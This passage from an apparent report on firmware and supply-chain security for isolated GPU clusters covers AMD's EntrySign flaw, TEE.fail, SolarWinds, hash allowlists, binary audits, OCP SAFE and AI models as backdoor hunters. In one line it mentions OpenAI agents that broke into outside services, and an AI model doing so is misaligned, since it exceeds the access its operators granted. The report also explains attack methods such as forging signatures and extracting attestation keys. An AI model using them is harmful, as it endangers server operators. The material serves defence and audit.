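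*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) reproduces much of Google's report, which gives the details. A signature protects a file only if nobody can make a second file with the same hash. AMD had computed its hash with CMAC, which was designed instead to let two parties who share a secret key confirm that a message came from one of them. Anyone who knows the key can work out how to change a message without changing the CMAC output.

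Every AMD processor needs the key to check updates, so an attacker had to extract it from only one. The researchers recognised the key from an old first-generation Zen processor as an example key in a publication by NIST, the US standards agency. AMD had reused it until at least the fourth generation. With the key, the researchers could forge public keys that the CPU accepted as AMD's, and create microcode that passed verification with a signature AMD had made for something else.

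AMD rates the flaw at 7.2 out of 10 and notes that an attacker needs administrator access to the server. AMD's confidential-computing mode is supposed to protect a virtual machine even from the server's administrator, but malicious microcode removes that protection. AMD's table of affected server processors runs from the first Zen-based EPYC series to the 9005 series, which AMD added in April 2025.

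By checking the Linux package signature on import, the operator would still have caught a forged microcode file that the CPU would have accepted, because the package system does not use AMD's weak hash. As with Supermicro, an intruder on the server could have bypassed the import check.

AMD gave its customers a fix in December 2024, less than three months after Google's report. The fix replaced the hash function and updated a separate security processor, so that the repaired check is in place before the main processor cores can load an altered update. On processors with AMD's newest encrypted mode, a virtual machine can confirm through attestation that the server has the fix. AMD responded well, and much faster than Supermicro. However, operators receive the fix through each server maker's BIOS update. ASUS mentioned the flaw on a download page about two weeks before the planned announcement,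 then removed it within a day or so. An attacker who noticed the mention would have had a head start on every operator still waiting for the update.

In an isolated cluster, an operator who imports the microcode package without the matching BIOS and kernel could make a server less secure than before. According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), a server without the BIOS fix cannot load newer microcode from the operating system. Updated Linux kernels detect this and select the last compatible version, from October 2025. An older kernel may instead leave the processor with the much older microcode in its BIOS, which lacks earlier security fixes.

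### Forged evidence: TEE.fail

Attestation is supposed to catch problems that signature checks miss. It can rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE), which encrypts a program's memory so that even the server's administrator cannot read it, and which can produce signed reports of what it is running. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University forged attestation reports by attacking the TEEs of server CPUs.

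*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a small device that sits between the CPU and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. The team built it from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Intel's memory encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data in the same place always looks the same when encrypted. The researchers used these repetitions to recover a key that signs Intel's attestation reports from a server that was fully updated and had Intel's highest trust status.

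With that key, they could sign a report for a program that had no protection. They also presented a genuine NVIDIA GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran GPU workloads unprotected while passing NVIDIA's check. They did this without extracting a key from the GPU, because the forged CPU report made the software presenting the GPU attestation appear to be protected. This matters for NVIDIA's encrypted mode in general, because even Blackwell GPUs depend on the CPU's protected environment.

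In response to *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says that physical attacks of this kind remain outside what its product is meant to resist. AMD, whose newest server processors the researchers also attacked, takes the same position. Intel has also told the researchers that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption. The usual remedies, such as rotating a key or patching faster, do not help if an attacker can extract the next key in the same way.

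Intel's position is easier to accept for an operator that guards its own building than for one renting servers from a stranger. The attacker has to open the server. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker must also compromise the operating system kernel. Guards, locked racks and supervision of maintenance staff make physical access difficult for outsiders, but insiders and people who handle the servers before delivery are still a concern.

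However, an attacker would not need physical access to the cluster. They could take a key from an Intel server bought on the open market and use it from a compromised server inside the cluster. An ordinary verifier would accept the forged report as coming from a genuine Intel machine. Chuang and colleagues suggest keeping a list of individual CPUs known to be in secure places and giving secrets only to those CPUs. This is easy in an isolated cluster, whose operator knows exactly which processors it has bought, though it would be inconvenient for a public network that anyone may join. Checking GPUs against a similar list, which an operator should already do after an update, would have exposed a report from a GPU in another computer.

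### Authentic but harmful code: SolarWinds

The SolarWinds attackers got altered code into an update of Orion, the company's network-monitoring program, without stealing a signing key or breaking a check. The US Government Accountability Office's *Cybersecurity* (2022) dates the intrusion into the company to as early as January 2019 and attributes it to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The attackers first tested whether they could slip altered code into a release. In October 2019 SolarWinds sent customers an Orion update that contained the test code, as Krebs on Security (2021) reported, and nobody raised an alarm.

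The real backdoor followed in February 2020. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, which helped with the investigation, explains why the developers did not notice it. The attackers had placed a program on the server that compiled Orion. Whenever a build began, the program replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor and restored the original afterwards. It first checked that the file was the version the attackers expected, because a mismatch could have broken the build and alerted the developers. SolarWinds then signed the resulting software and distributed it as usual.

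SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update. Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents* gives the company's estimate that the attackers went on to break into fewer than 100 of them, and a count of nine US federal agencies that were breached. The attack came to light after the security company FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020 and later informed SolarWinds, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*.

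This update would have passed every offline check, including attestation, because SolarWinds did not know that its code was compromised and would have published the matching hash. Reading SolarWinds' source code would not have revealed the backdoor either, because the altered file existed only during the build.

An air gap would have limited the damage, because the attackers controlled the backdoor remotely and a server with no outside connection could not have received their instructions or sent them anything. But an air gap would not stop harmful code that needs no instructions. An isolated operator would also have depended on someone like FireEye to find the problem, and on hearing about it.

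SolarWinds' *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* describes how the company changed its build process. The company now creates each build machine for a single task and destroys it afterwards, so attackers cannot remain on it. It builds its software in more than one separate environment, including one with no internet access, and signs a record of each step. It has also changed its compilation so that the same source always produces identical output. If an attacker compromised one build machine, its output would visibly differ from that of the others.

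These changes are sensible and address what went wrong. But SolarWinds does the comparison itself, so customers still have to trust the company to do it properly. Customers could repeat it if they had the source code, which they do have for NVIDIA's open kernel modules. For GSP-RM and the CUDA libraries, only NVIDIA can compare two builds.

### Second signatures and the operator's own list

An operator can depend less on one vendor's signature by requiring a second approval. The simplest way is to run only files whose hashes are on a list the operator has approved. Linux adopted such a list for AMD's microcode after EntrySign. With a change by kernel developer Borislav Petkov, in *x86/microcode/AMD*, Linux loads a microcode file only if the kernel already contains its SHA-256 hash. This blocks forged files even when their signatures satisfy the CPU, because SHA-256 does not have CMAC's weakness.

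An operator could do the same for GPU firmware. The open kernel module passes GSP-RM to the GPU, so an operator who compiles the module could add a check against a list of approved hashes. An attacker who controls the kernel could remove that check, and Linux's microcode check can also be turned off. A list that the server enforces therefore protects better against bad deliveries than against intruders. It would be safer if the device itself required two signatures, much as the flexHEG proposal would require approval from several parties, but manufacturers would have to build that in.

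A second organisation's signature is only as useful as the checks that organisation made before signing. Companies that distribute Linux already sign packages containing vendor firmware, but Red Hat acknowledges in *CVE-2024-36347* that it has "very limited to no visibility and control" over such binaries and in most cases merely passes them on. Its signature is still useful evidence that many customers received the same file, but it does not show that anyone outside the vendor has examined the code.

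| What failed | Operator's list of approved hashes | Second signer who rebuilds the code from source |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's key stolen | Stops the forged file, if the approved hash came from a separate source | Stops it |
| Device checks the wrong bytes | Stops an altered file at import, but not an upload by an intruder | The same, unless the device demands both signatures |
| Device uses a weak hash | Stops the forged file while the kernel is intact | The same, unless the device demands both signatures with a sound hash |
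| Attestation key extracted | No help; the operator needs a list of approved CPUs | No help |
| Vendor's build system compromised | No help, since the operator approves the file that everyone received | Stops it, if the second build machine is clean |

The second signer also has to be independent. If the same company had made both signatures on the same build server, the compromised Orion update would have carried both. External roots of trust have a similar limit. The separate controller that helps check firmware on some H100 boards may catch an error in the GPU's own check, but firmware signed with a stolen key that both accept would pass both checks.

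Approval lists need regular work as well. Ubuntu records 13 changes to the Linux microcode code across six kernel releases, including corrections for processor models that the developers had forgotten. In April, Petkov (2025) extended the check to the Zen 5 generation, partly because people were extracting microcode from BIOS packages and passing it around. An outdated list blocks genuine fixes along with forgeries. An isolated operator who keeps such a list needs someone with the authority to approve an urgent update the day it arrives, and a second person to confirm the hash.

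## Auditing binaries without the source code

A list of approved hashes controls which files a server runs, but someone first has to decide which files belong on it. For GSP-RM, the CUDA libraries and most BMC firmware, the operator has to decide without the source code. Skilled people can still learn a good deal from a binary, as NVIDIA's own security researchers have done with a supplier's firmware.

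### Reading the machine code

A compiler turns source code into the instructions that a processor runs. Disassembly turns the bytes of a binary back into a list of those instructions, and decompilation tries to rebuild something like the original source from that list. The compiler has usually discarded the names of functions and variables, and it may have merged functions or reordered instructions to make the program faster. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński et al., 2026) shows a decompiled backdoor whose functions and variables have names like FUN_00130550 and bVar49, which an experienced reader can follow, but only slowly.

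The result also depends on the decompiler. Grabowski and colleagues tried three on a 50 MB web server written in Go. Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency, took 40 minutes to load the file and gave incorrect output. Radare2, also free, loaded it in six minutes but produced poor code. IDA Pro, a commercial tool, loaded it in five minutes and produced usable code.

Reading a binary is a good way to find hard-coded passwords, undocumented commands, missing checks and calls to known unsafe functions, but only if the file is not encrypted. NVIDIA's GSP firmware appears not to be encrypted as a whole, because threedots.ovh could separate its code from its data. However, its main block of code is about 9.7 MB. The GSP is a RISC-V processor, whose instructions normally take two or four bytes, so the block holds at least 2.4 million instructions. Someone who read one per second,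 40 hours a week, would need about four months to read them all, not counting time for analysis.

Much of that code also reads and writes GPU registers, small storage locations that control the hardware. NVIDIA has not published what most of them do, so an auditor may see that GSP-RM writes a 1 to a certain address without knowing what effect it has.

### Eighteen flaws in a BMC

Working from a device image of AMI's BMC firmware, NVIDIA's offensive security team found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits.

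Some of the flaws concerned the login. The BMC still had a weakness, public since 2013, that leaks a hash of a user's password to anyone who knows a valid username. An attacker can then guess the password offline. Response times also revealed usernames, because the BMC compared names one character at a time and stopped at the first mismatch, so a guess with more correct letters at the start took slightly longer to fail. An attacker who can measure this needs at most 208 different guesses to find a name of eight lower-case letters, instead of up to about 209 billion, although each guess may need repeating to get a clear timing.

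The BMC stored its users' encrypted passwords in a database, next to the keys that decrypt them. The team found an interface for querying the database and recovered every username and password.

Another undocumented interface let any logged-in user read and write the management program's memory. The program always loaded at the same address, so the team could find and turn on a hidden setting that enabled file downloads. A further flaw let them download files outside the permitted folder, including the file containing the BMC's password hashes.

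They then moved from the BMC to the server. They used the remote keyboard and screen to change the start-up settings, and got full command-line access to the operating system without a password. Secure Boot was already off on that machine, but they showed they could have turned it off by writing to the server's flash chip through the BMC.

An attacker could exploit the most serious flaw without logging in. The code that handled login attempts copied the user's input into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length, then immediately called a function through a stored address. An attacker could send a long input to make the BMC run code of their choice. The firmware lacked several standard protections that make such attacks harder, such as loading programs at random addresses and refusing to run code from memory that holds temporary data. An analyst can often check a binary for these protections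 within minutes, so this is a good first test for any firmware that an operator plans to import.

AMI fixed the flaws, and NVIDIA published its own vulnerability notices at the same time to warn its customers sooner. The team could also check AMI's patches without the source. The case is good evidence that an outside team can find severe mistakes in a binary. It is weaker evidence that a team could do the same with GSP-RM, because this kind of BMC firmware is much like an ordinary Linux system, with familiar programs and a network interface to attack.

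### Fuzzing and comparing versions

Fuzzing means sending a program many malformed inputs and recording which ones crash it. It is good at finding memory errors in code that handles external data. A fuzzer would have had a fair chance of finding the BMC's login flaw, since a long enough input would probably crash the service.

A fuzzer can also track which parts of an ordinary program each input reaches, and build new inputs from those that reached new code, but firmware on a GPU doesn't allow this. An operator could modify the open kernel module to send malformed requests to GSP-RM, since the published source shows the message format. But if the GSP stopped responding, the operator might learn only the name of the function and the length of the wait, like the forum user whose request timed out. Running the firmware in an emulator would reveal more, if someone could write one that imitates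 the undocumented registers. Fuzzing also misses faults that cause no visible symptom.

Comparing successive versions of a binary takes less work than reading either one in full. Comparison tools match the functions in the two versions and list those that differ. If NVIDIA describes a release as a fix for one memory error and the code that checks signatures has also changed, an analyst knows where to look first. The method is also useful for checking whether a fix is complete, since some are not, including Supermicro's first repair of its BMC. But the comparison is of little help if a new compiler has changed almost every function, and it will not reveal a backdoor that was already in the first version.

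### Watching the traffic around an H100

Gu and colleagues studied the H100's encrypted mode from the outside. They gave one GPU to a protected virtual machine, where they logged what the open kernel modules did. They also looked at what an attacker could see from the host, which this mode treats as hostile.

The researchers first logged the requests that the kernel module sends to GSP-RM. Each request carries a numeric code, and they made the log readable by using NVIDIA's software development kit to find the names of 1,588 command types. They then dumped the memory through which the requests pass. The contents of each request were encrypted, but the headers were not, and neither was a table of 129 addresses that leads to every item in the two queues. An attacker could follow the progress of requests and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop them.

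They examined five other routes between the CPU and the GPU in a similar way.

| Route | What Gu and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Requests to GSP-RM | Encrypted contents; readable and changeable headers |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Encrypted, but large transfers take measurably longer, which may reveal their size |
| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted; an exposed pointer shows when a new fault occurs, a low risk |
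| Memory shared by CPU and GPU | Mostly encrypted; one command queue is unprotected, though signed commands may prevent its misuse |
| Erasing of freed GPU memory | Signed commands that an attacker can read; unprotected completion signals |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown |

They also tested the firewall that is supposed to hide the GPU's registers from the host. The registers appear to the host as a 16 MB window, which they read four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. With the encrypted mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value and 80.25% returned an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error, and 1,042 fields, about 0.02%, still returned a non-zero value.

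The firewall evidently does most of what NVIDIA promises. The host needs some registers to manage the GPU, so not all of the 1,042 readable fields are necessarily flaws. But without documentation, nobody outside NVIDIA can tell which are harmless, and Gu and colleagues asked the company to explain. A zero can mean either a blocked register or an empty address. The scan only read the registers, so it doesn't show which ones the host could still write to.

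For CUDA, the route that model weights take into the GPU, the researchers logged the kernel modules and OpenSSL, the encryption library. They saw the CUDA driver collect two sets of keys, one for SEC2 and one for the copy engines. Everything after that happened inside NVIDIA's closed libraries and was not visible from the kernel. The researchers could work out what those libraries should encrypt, but marked both confidentiality and integrity with a question mark.

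libcuda runs on the server's CPU, so ordinary disassembly could fill part of that gap. Logging at the boundary has a more basic limit, in that it records only what happens during the test. Code that waits for a certain date or a certain model produces no unusual traffic until then.

### Tests on delivery

An operator can also test a device's behaviour before accepting it. Thiergart and colleagues suggest offering an accelerator unsigned firmware to see whether it refuses it. This test gives a clear result and requires no knowledge of how the firmware works. If the accelerator accepts the firmware, the operator has good reason to return the hardware.

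A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because it depends on which files the tester tried. Supermicro's BMC would have rejected a file with one altered byte in the signed part, but it accepted a file in which Binarly had altered the table of signed parts. A useful test would therefore include files with a rearranged layout and older signed versions that the device should reject, and would cover every route by which firmware can reach the device, including the BMC.

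Testing only a sample of GPUs can also miss tampering. If someone had tampered with 1% of the GPUs in a large shipment, a random sample of 100 would include none of the altered ones about 37% of the time, rising to 99% if only one GPU in 10,000 were affected. For firmware, the operator can attest every GPU instead, but there is no equivalent check for altered hardware.

### Why a backdoor is harder to rule out

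An analyst can prove that a binary has a flaw with a single example, such as a working exploit, but ruling out a backdoor would require accounting for everything the code can do. Nobody can do this for millions of instructions that control undocumented hardware.

Someone who plants a backdoor can put it where auditors are unlikely to look. Suppose the firmware obeys a secret 16-byte command. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so a fuzzer that has to guess the command has practically no chance of finding it, and recorded traffic will not contain it unless an attacker uses it during the test. An auditor who reads the function that checks for the command might notice the comparison, so the backdoor may instead be disguised as a mistake, such as a missing length check.

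Even when analysts find a vulnerability, they may not be able to tell whether it was planted or left by accident. The BMC's undocumented memory interface and hidden setting look like leftovers from debugging and probably are, but a spy who had planted them would have wanted them to look that way. AMD's reuse of a published example key was presumably an accident too.

Whether a flaw was deliberate or accidental matters less to most operators than it seems, because they have to fix it either way. It matters when they decide whether to keep trusting the supplier, or how to interpret an audit that found nothing. Finding eighteen flaws in one firmware package does not show that the team found them all.

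### What the licences allow

NVIDIA's CUDA toolkit licence forbids customers from reverse engineering, decompiling or disassembling the toolkit, and NVIDIA's driver licence has a similar ban for the parts that come as binaries. The open kernel modules are exempt because they have open-source licences.

Local law may override some of this. In the European Union, a lawful user may observe and test a program while running it, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a lawful purchaser may also decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation. US copyright law has an exemption for good-faith security research, but a customer who relies on it may still be in breach of contract. An operator who intends to reverse-engineer libcuda or GSP-RM should ask for written permission before signing the purchase order, when it has the most leverage.

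A customer with enough leverage can ask for more than permission to disassemble. It can ask to see the source.

### The Huawei centre

The UK government obtained this from Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to examine products that British networks used. A Huawei subsidiary owned it, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority, approved its programme of work. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), the centre's 39 staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and outside auditors checked each year that the staff could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

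HCSEC's evaluators, who had access to the source code, completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to network operators, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's 2019 report. They compared two releases of the software for a mobile base station. The first contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, in four versions. The second had six, but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating to 2006.

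The same review shows why an auditor with the source should look at the binary too. Huawei's rules required developers to use versions of common memory-copying functions that check that the data fits. In the binary from one network-facing board, about 11% of the direct calls to memory-copying functions went to unsafe versions. In the source, reviewers found definitions that replaced a safe function with an unsafe one during compilation. A developer who called the safe function got the unsafe one, and someone who read only that line would have approved it.

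The NCSC described the defects as a matter of basic engineering competence and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. The NCSC could offer only limited assurance, partly because the centre could not establish binary equivalence. Staff could read Huawei's source code but could not show that the equipment in British networks ran a program compiled from it.

Four products were supposed to show that repeatable builds were possible. By the end of 2018, the centre had managed one for only a single product, a piece of broadband equipment, and no UK operator could install that version because it depended on other versions they did not have. The cause was the way Huawei compiled its software. Build machines contained source code and other files left over from earlier builds. Some compilers gave different results from the same source, or changed their optimisation depending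 on the machine's settings. Supposedly identical versions of a component differed significantly. The NCSC and the centre concluded that it would be better to redesign the whole process than to keep trying to reproduce its output.

In 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei supplied eight builds that met the NCSC's criteria. It also promised binary equivalence for official releases of all the carrier products it sold in the UK from that December. The board still saw no overall improvement in the quality of the software, and it had already pointed out that poor source code can also match its binary.

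Political disputes also limited what the centre could do. US sanctions on Huawei made the staff less productive, and in July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain products because a change in US rules would make it harder to provide sufficient assurance for them. A review centre for NVIDIA's firmware could face similar disputes if a foreign government ran it. It would also need a customer as important to NVIDIA as the British market was to Huawei, probably a government or several large operators acting together.

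### Reproducible builds

Reproducible builds could have prevented Huawei's trouble. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets exactly the same bytes. Ordinary builds often differ for trivial reasons. The compiler may insert the time or a folder name, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. Developers have to find and remove these differences one by one.

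For GSP-RM, the procedure could work as follows.

1. NVIDIA gives an independent reviewer the source, the compiler and the build settings, under a confidentiality agreement.
2. The reviewer examines the source and compiles it on a machine that NVIDIA does not control.
3. The reviewer compares the result with the firmware that NVIDIA released, leaving out the signature, which only NVIDIA can produce.
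4. If they match, the reviewer publishes the hash of the released file and confirms which measurement in the RIM belongs to it.

An operator can then check the imported file against the published hash and use attestation to confirm that the GPU started that firmware. People outside NVIDIA have then checked each link from the source to the running GPU, without NVIDIA having to publish any code. Without the second and third steps, the GPU may be running a different program from the one the reviewer read. Those steps would also expose an attack like the one on SolarWinds, unless the attackers had tampered with the compiler that NVIDIA handed over.

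### Third-party reviews under OCP SAFE

The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that develops open designs for data-centre hardware, runs a programme that covers part of this procedure. Cloud companies used to commission their own audits of device firmware, and nobody else benefited from the results. In October 2023 Microsoft, Google and OCP launched the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (SAFE) programme, which lets a vendor have its firmware reviewed once and share a short report with everyone. Microsoft's *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023) names AMD as one of the first to prototype such a report, for its MI300X accelerators. The memory maker SK hynix published one for a solid-state drive.

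*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes how NCC Group, one of the approved reviewers, conducts its reviews. The vendor supplies design documents, circuit diagrams and access to its engineers. The reviewers start with a threat model and then work at up to three levels. At the first level, they look for exploitable flaws, sometimes by reading the source code. At the second, they examine the trust between a device's components. On one product, they found that an unclear boundary between the main system and a new protected environment let one attack the other. The third level covers physical attacks. In a recent test, they quickly showed that disturbing a device's main chip could plausibly make it skip its firmware checks.

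This review goes much deeper than anything an outsider could do with a binary. The programme's weakness is that the vendor controls what becomes public. The detailed findings go to the vendor, and the reviewers publish the short report only if the vendor asks them to. The reviewers can refuse to issue a report if the vendor withheld too much information. A missing report may mean that nobody has reviewed the device, or that the vendor did not like the result.

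SAFE reviews have no pass or fail result, so a published report does not mean that the firmware passed. AMI's description of itself as "OCP S.A.F.E Approved" can obscure this. AMI had the community editions of its BIOS and BMC firmware reviewed in 2024, and an operator should check whether its servers run one of those editions before relying on that review. The Open Compute Project warns that a conflict of interest would reduce the value of a reviewer's reports.

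A 71-page report by NCC Group (2023) illustrates what a full review contains. It covers Caliptra, a root of trust that chip makers can build into data-centre processors. Microsoft commissioned the review, which took place in August and September 2023. Caliptra is open source, so readers can compare the findings with the code, which they could not do for an accelerator with closed firmware.

In January 2026 OCP added S.O.L.I.D., a list of security requirements described in *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a Semiconductor Engineering article that promotes a reviewer's services. For example, devices must prevent a return to older firmware, and a root of trust must measure the firmware and make the result available for attestation. If a device misses a requirement, the reviewer records whether it is secure anyway. Citing such a list in a purchase contract is easier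 for operators than writing their own.

SAFE's review of each new firmware release focuses on what has changed, which suits a vendor that ships updates every few months. But Kondziela and colleagues don't mention the reviewer compiling the source and comparing the result with the released file. An operator who wants to rely on a SAFE report should ask the vendor whether anyone made that comparison.

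### AI models as binary analysts

Reviews on this scale are expensive. In 2020 the Huawei centre produced 30 reports with 39 staff, or about 1.3 staff-years per report, though the pandemic disrupted work that year. AI models could make such reviews much cheaper, since they can read machine code at any hour for very little money.

Grabowski and colleagues measured how well models find deliberate backdoors. They took open-source network programs, added backdoors, and compiled them without the names that make analysis easier. The model got the binary and free analysis tools, and in most tasks it had to give the address of the function containing the backdoor. The backdoors were simple, and a skilled person would find them fairly easily. Claude Opus 4.6, then the best performer, found 49% of them.

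In one successful test, Claude Opus 4.5 took five minutes to find a backdoor that researchers had hidden in a web server. The backdoor ran any command an attacker placed in a certain part of a web request. The model first searched the text in the binary and found nothing. It then listed the outside functions that each library used, found one that runs commands, and traced it back to the backdoor.

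In another test, the backdoor was in a program that hands out network addresses, and it ran commands that arrived in a network message. Claude Opus 4.6 located the function containing the backdoor but dismissed it. It attributed the call that runs a command to a legitimate feature without checking where the command came from. Backdoors in real firmware would be better disguised than this one.

The models also raised false alarms in 28% of tests on clean binaries. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the ranking for the same benchmark, lists one model that found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms and another that found 49% but raised false alarms on 17% of clean files. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical detector needs a false-alarm rate below 0.001%. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would require testing about 300,000 clean files without a false alarm,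 whereas the benchmark has 33 tasks in total.

These results are from early 2026 and almost certainly understate what current models can do. The best score on the benchmark had already risen from 21% for a model released in March 2025. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, reports that by November 2026 agents had found, confirmed and patched flaws in real software without human help. The OpenAI agents that broke into outside services in July did so partly through previously unknown flaws. The survey covers software in general, so it does not give a detection rate for firmware.

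Deliberate concealment is still an obstacle. The security company Quarkslab gave AI agents a series of binaries with increasingly strong protection against analysis and asked them to recover hidden text. In *Defeating AI assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to*, Quarkslab concluded that a customer who believed AI had made such protection pointless was neither right nor entirely wrong.

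Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.5* reports 99 runs for $204.88, or about $2 and 27 minutes each, although some were easy exercises in using the tools. At that price, an operator could examine 100 files ten times each for about $2,000, and repeat this for every release. But at a false-alarm rate of 17%, a single pass over 100 clean files would produce about 17 false reports for someone to investigate.

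An agent helps more with finding ordinary flaws than with ruling out backdoors. It can often prove that an ordinary flaw is real by writing an exploit, which leaves a person little to check. Before each import, an operator can routinely run a search that once needed a specialist team. The effort needed for a first search for backdoors has fallen just as much, but a clean result proves little more than it did before, because the registers are still undocumented and a model cannot test behavior it cannot observe.

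Isolation is not much of an obstacle, since the operator can analyse a vendor's package on a connected machine before importing it, if the licence allows. Operators who prefer to do the work inside the cluster can use their own model, but should run it on different hardware from the kind they are auditing, because hostile GPU firmware could alter the model's answers.

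## Replacing closed drivers, firmware and libraries

An operator who cannot establish what a binary does could try to replace it, but how far this is possible depends on where the code runs. The operator's own CPUs will run any driver or library the operator compiles, so the obstacles there are the work of writing a replacement and a possible loss of speed. On the GPU, NVIDIA's signature check would reject even a perfect rewrite of GSP-RM.

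### Nova, the Linux kernel's own driver

NVIDIA's open modules already give operators a readable kernel driver, but NVIDIA develops them internally and the kernel's maintainers have not reviewed them. Nova avoids both problems. Its developers, some of them NVIDIA employees, write it in public as part of the Linux kernel, so a reviewer can see who made each change and why. Nova is written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors, such as the one in AMI's login code. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* describes it as the intended successor to Nouveau on GPUs from the Turing generation onwards.

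The driver has two main parts. Nova-core starts the GSP and exchanges messages with it, and nova-drm lets programs use the GPU. If several virtual machines share a GPU, the host needs only nova-core and a small driver that divides up the GPU, while each virtual machine runs both parts. A crash in nova-drm then affects one virtual machine, not the whole server.

Nova can be much simpler than Nouveau because most of the hardware details that Nouveau's developers had to reverse engineer are now inside NVIDIA's GSP firmware. An operator who switched from NVIDIA's modules to Nova would therefore depend on GSP-RM as much as before. The Hopper and Blackwell patches of March 2026 include code to extract the signature of the GSP's first program and to start that program through the FSP's chain of trust. Nova supplies the signed files, but the GPU still verifies them before running them.

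Closed firmware also causes problems that Nova's developers can only work around. A May 2026 patch series for unloading the driver mentioned a bug in the Blackwell VBIOS that sometimes leaves the GPU unusable after a reset until someone reboots the server. Only NVIDIA can fix the VBIOS. The same series dealt with a GSP that kept running after Nova had stopped and could still try to access server memory that the kernel might since have given to another program. The developers could fix this themselves by shutting down the GSP properly.

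Nova made steady progress in 2026 but did not become usable for training. A spring version archived by LWN ran on one Turing card and one Blackwell workstation card, and its test output shows that it identified each GPU correctly. In mid-2026 Danilo Krummrich, who maintains Nova, asked the kernel's graphics maintainers to accept support for Hopper, Blackwell and the A100's chip. Krummrich did not apply the patches that let nova-drm call nova-core until 29 June. Further work on starting the GSP and handling firmware followed for Linux 7.3, according to Open Source For You's *NVIDIA Nova Driver Gains Linux 7.3 Support*.

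*Nova* (Krummrich and Hubbard, 2026), a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference in October, still presented the driver as under development. *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova* (Maldonado, 2026) reported in November that part of the driver's support for sharing a GPU between virtual machines will enter Linux 7.5 and the rest no earlier than 7.6. A new kernel version usually comes out every nine or ten weeks, so 7.6 would appear around the middle of 2027.

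NVIDIA's CUDA libraries are written for NVIDIA's own kernel module and would need changes to run on Nova. LPC's *Nova GPU Workshop*, an earlier session at the same conference, listed CUDA as a topic alongside the open computing interfaces Vulkan and OpenCL. The listing suggests that the NVIDIA engineer who led the discussion is interested in CUDA support, but it isn't a commitment to provide it. For now, a cluster that trains with CUDA needs NVIDIA's module or something that closely imitates it.

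### nvdriver

Eric Hartford, a developer known for the Dolphin language models, released such an imitation, nvdriver, on 29 November 2026. It replaces nvidia.ko, and CUDA programs are supposed to run on it unchanged. Hartford reverse engineered NVIDIA's driver 580.178.04 with the help of AI, which HardverFokusz.hu's *Nvdriver* (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Claude. Much of the code is in Rust, and version 0.2, released on 1 December, moved more of the memory management from C to Rust.

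*NVDRIVER will Nvidias GPU-Sperren knacken und taktet die V100 höher* (SecurityDog, 2026) reports that Hartford owned a Tesla V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017 that NVIDIA's open modules do not support. He also wanted to remove the software limits that NVIDIA uses to separate its cheaper products from its expensive ones. Owners of these older GPUs have a reason to look for an alternative, because NVIDIA now gives the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations only security updates. TweakTown's *NVIDIA releases new security driver for GTX 750 through GTX 10-series GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA plans to continue these updates through 2028.

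The V100 is also the GPU on which nvdriver makes the most closed code unnecessary. It has no GSP, so its resource manager runs on the server's CPU, where Hartford could replace it. The V100 still needs some signed firmware for its smaller processors. It is also old, and an H100 is nominally about eight times as fast at the 16-bit matrix arithmetic used in training. An operator who chose V100s to be able to read the driver would therefore need far more servers and electricity for the same work.

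The early headlines were about speed. On a server with eight V100s, the project measured memory bandwidth of 1,040.75 GB/s, 26.6% more than the 821.85 GB/s with NVIDIA's driver. WinFuture's *Nachgebauter Nvidia-Treiber umgeht GPU-Sperren, steigert Performance* (2026) attributes the increase to the memory clock, which nvdriver raises from 877.5 to 1,107 MHz. The V100's memory transfers 4,096 bits twice per clock cycle, or 1,024 bytes, so its theoretical bandwidth is about 899 GB/s at the normal clock and 1,134 GB/s at the higher one. Both drivers reached 91 to 92% of the theoretical figure, so the new code uses the memory about as efficiently as NVIDIA's.

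At the normal clock, the rewritten driver matched the bandwidth of NVIDIA's driver. Even with the faster memory, the language-model program llama.cpp generated text 3.5% more slowly than under NVIDIA's driver, though it processed prompts 13.2% faster. These results suggest that performance is not the main obstacle to replacing the kernel module, at least on this GPU.

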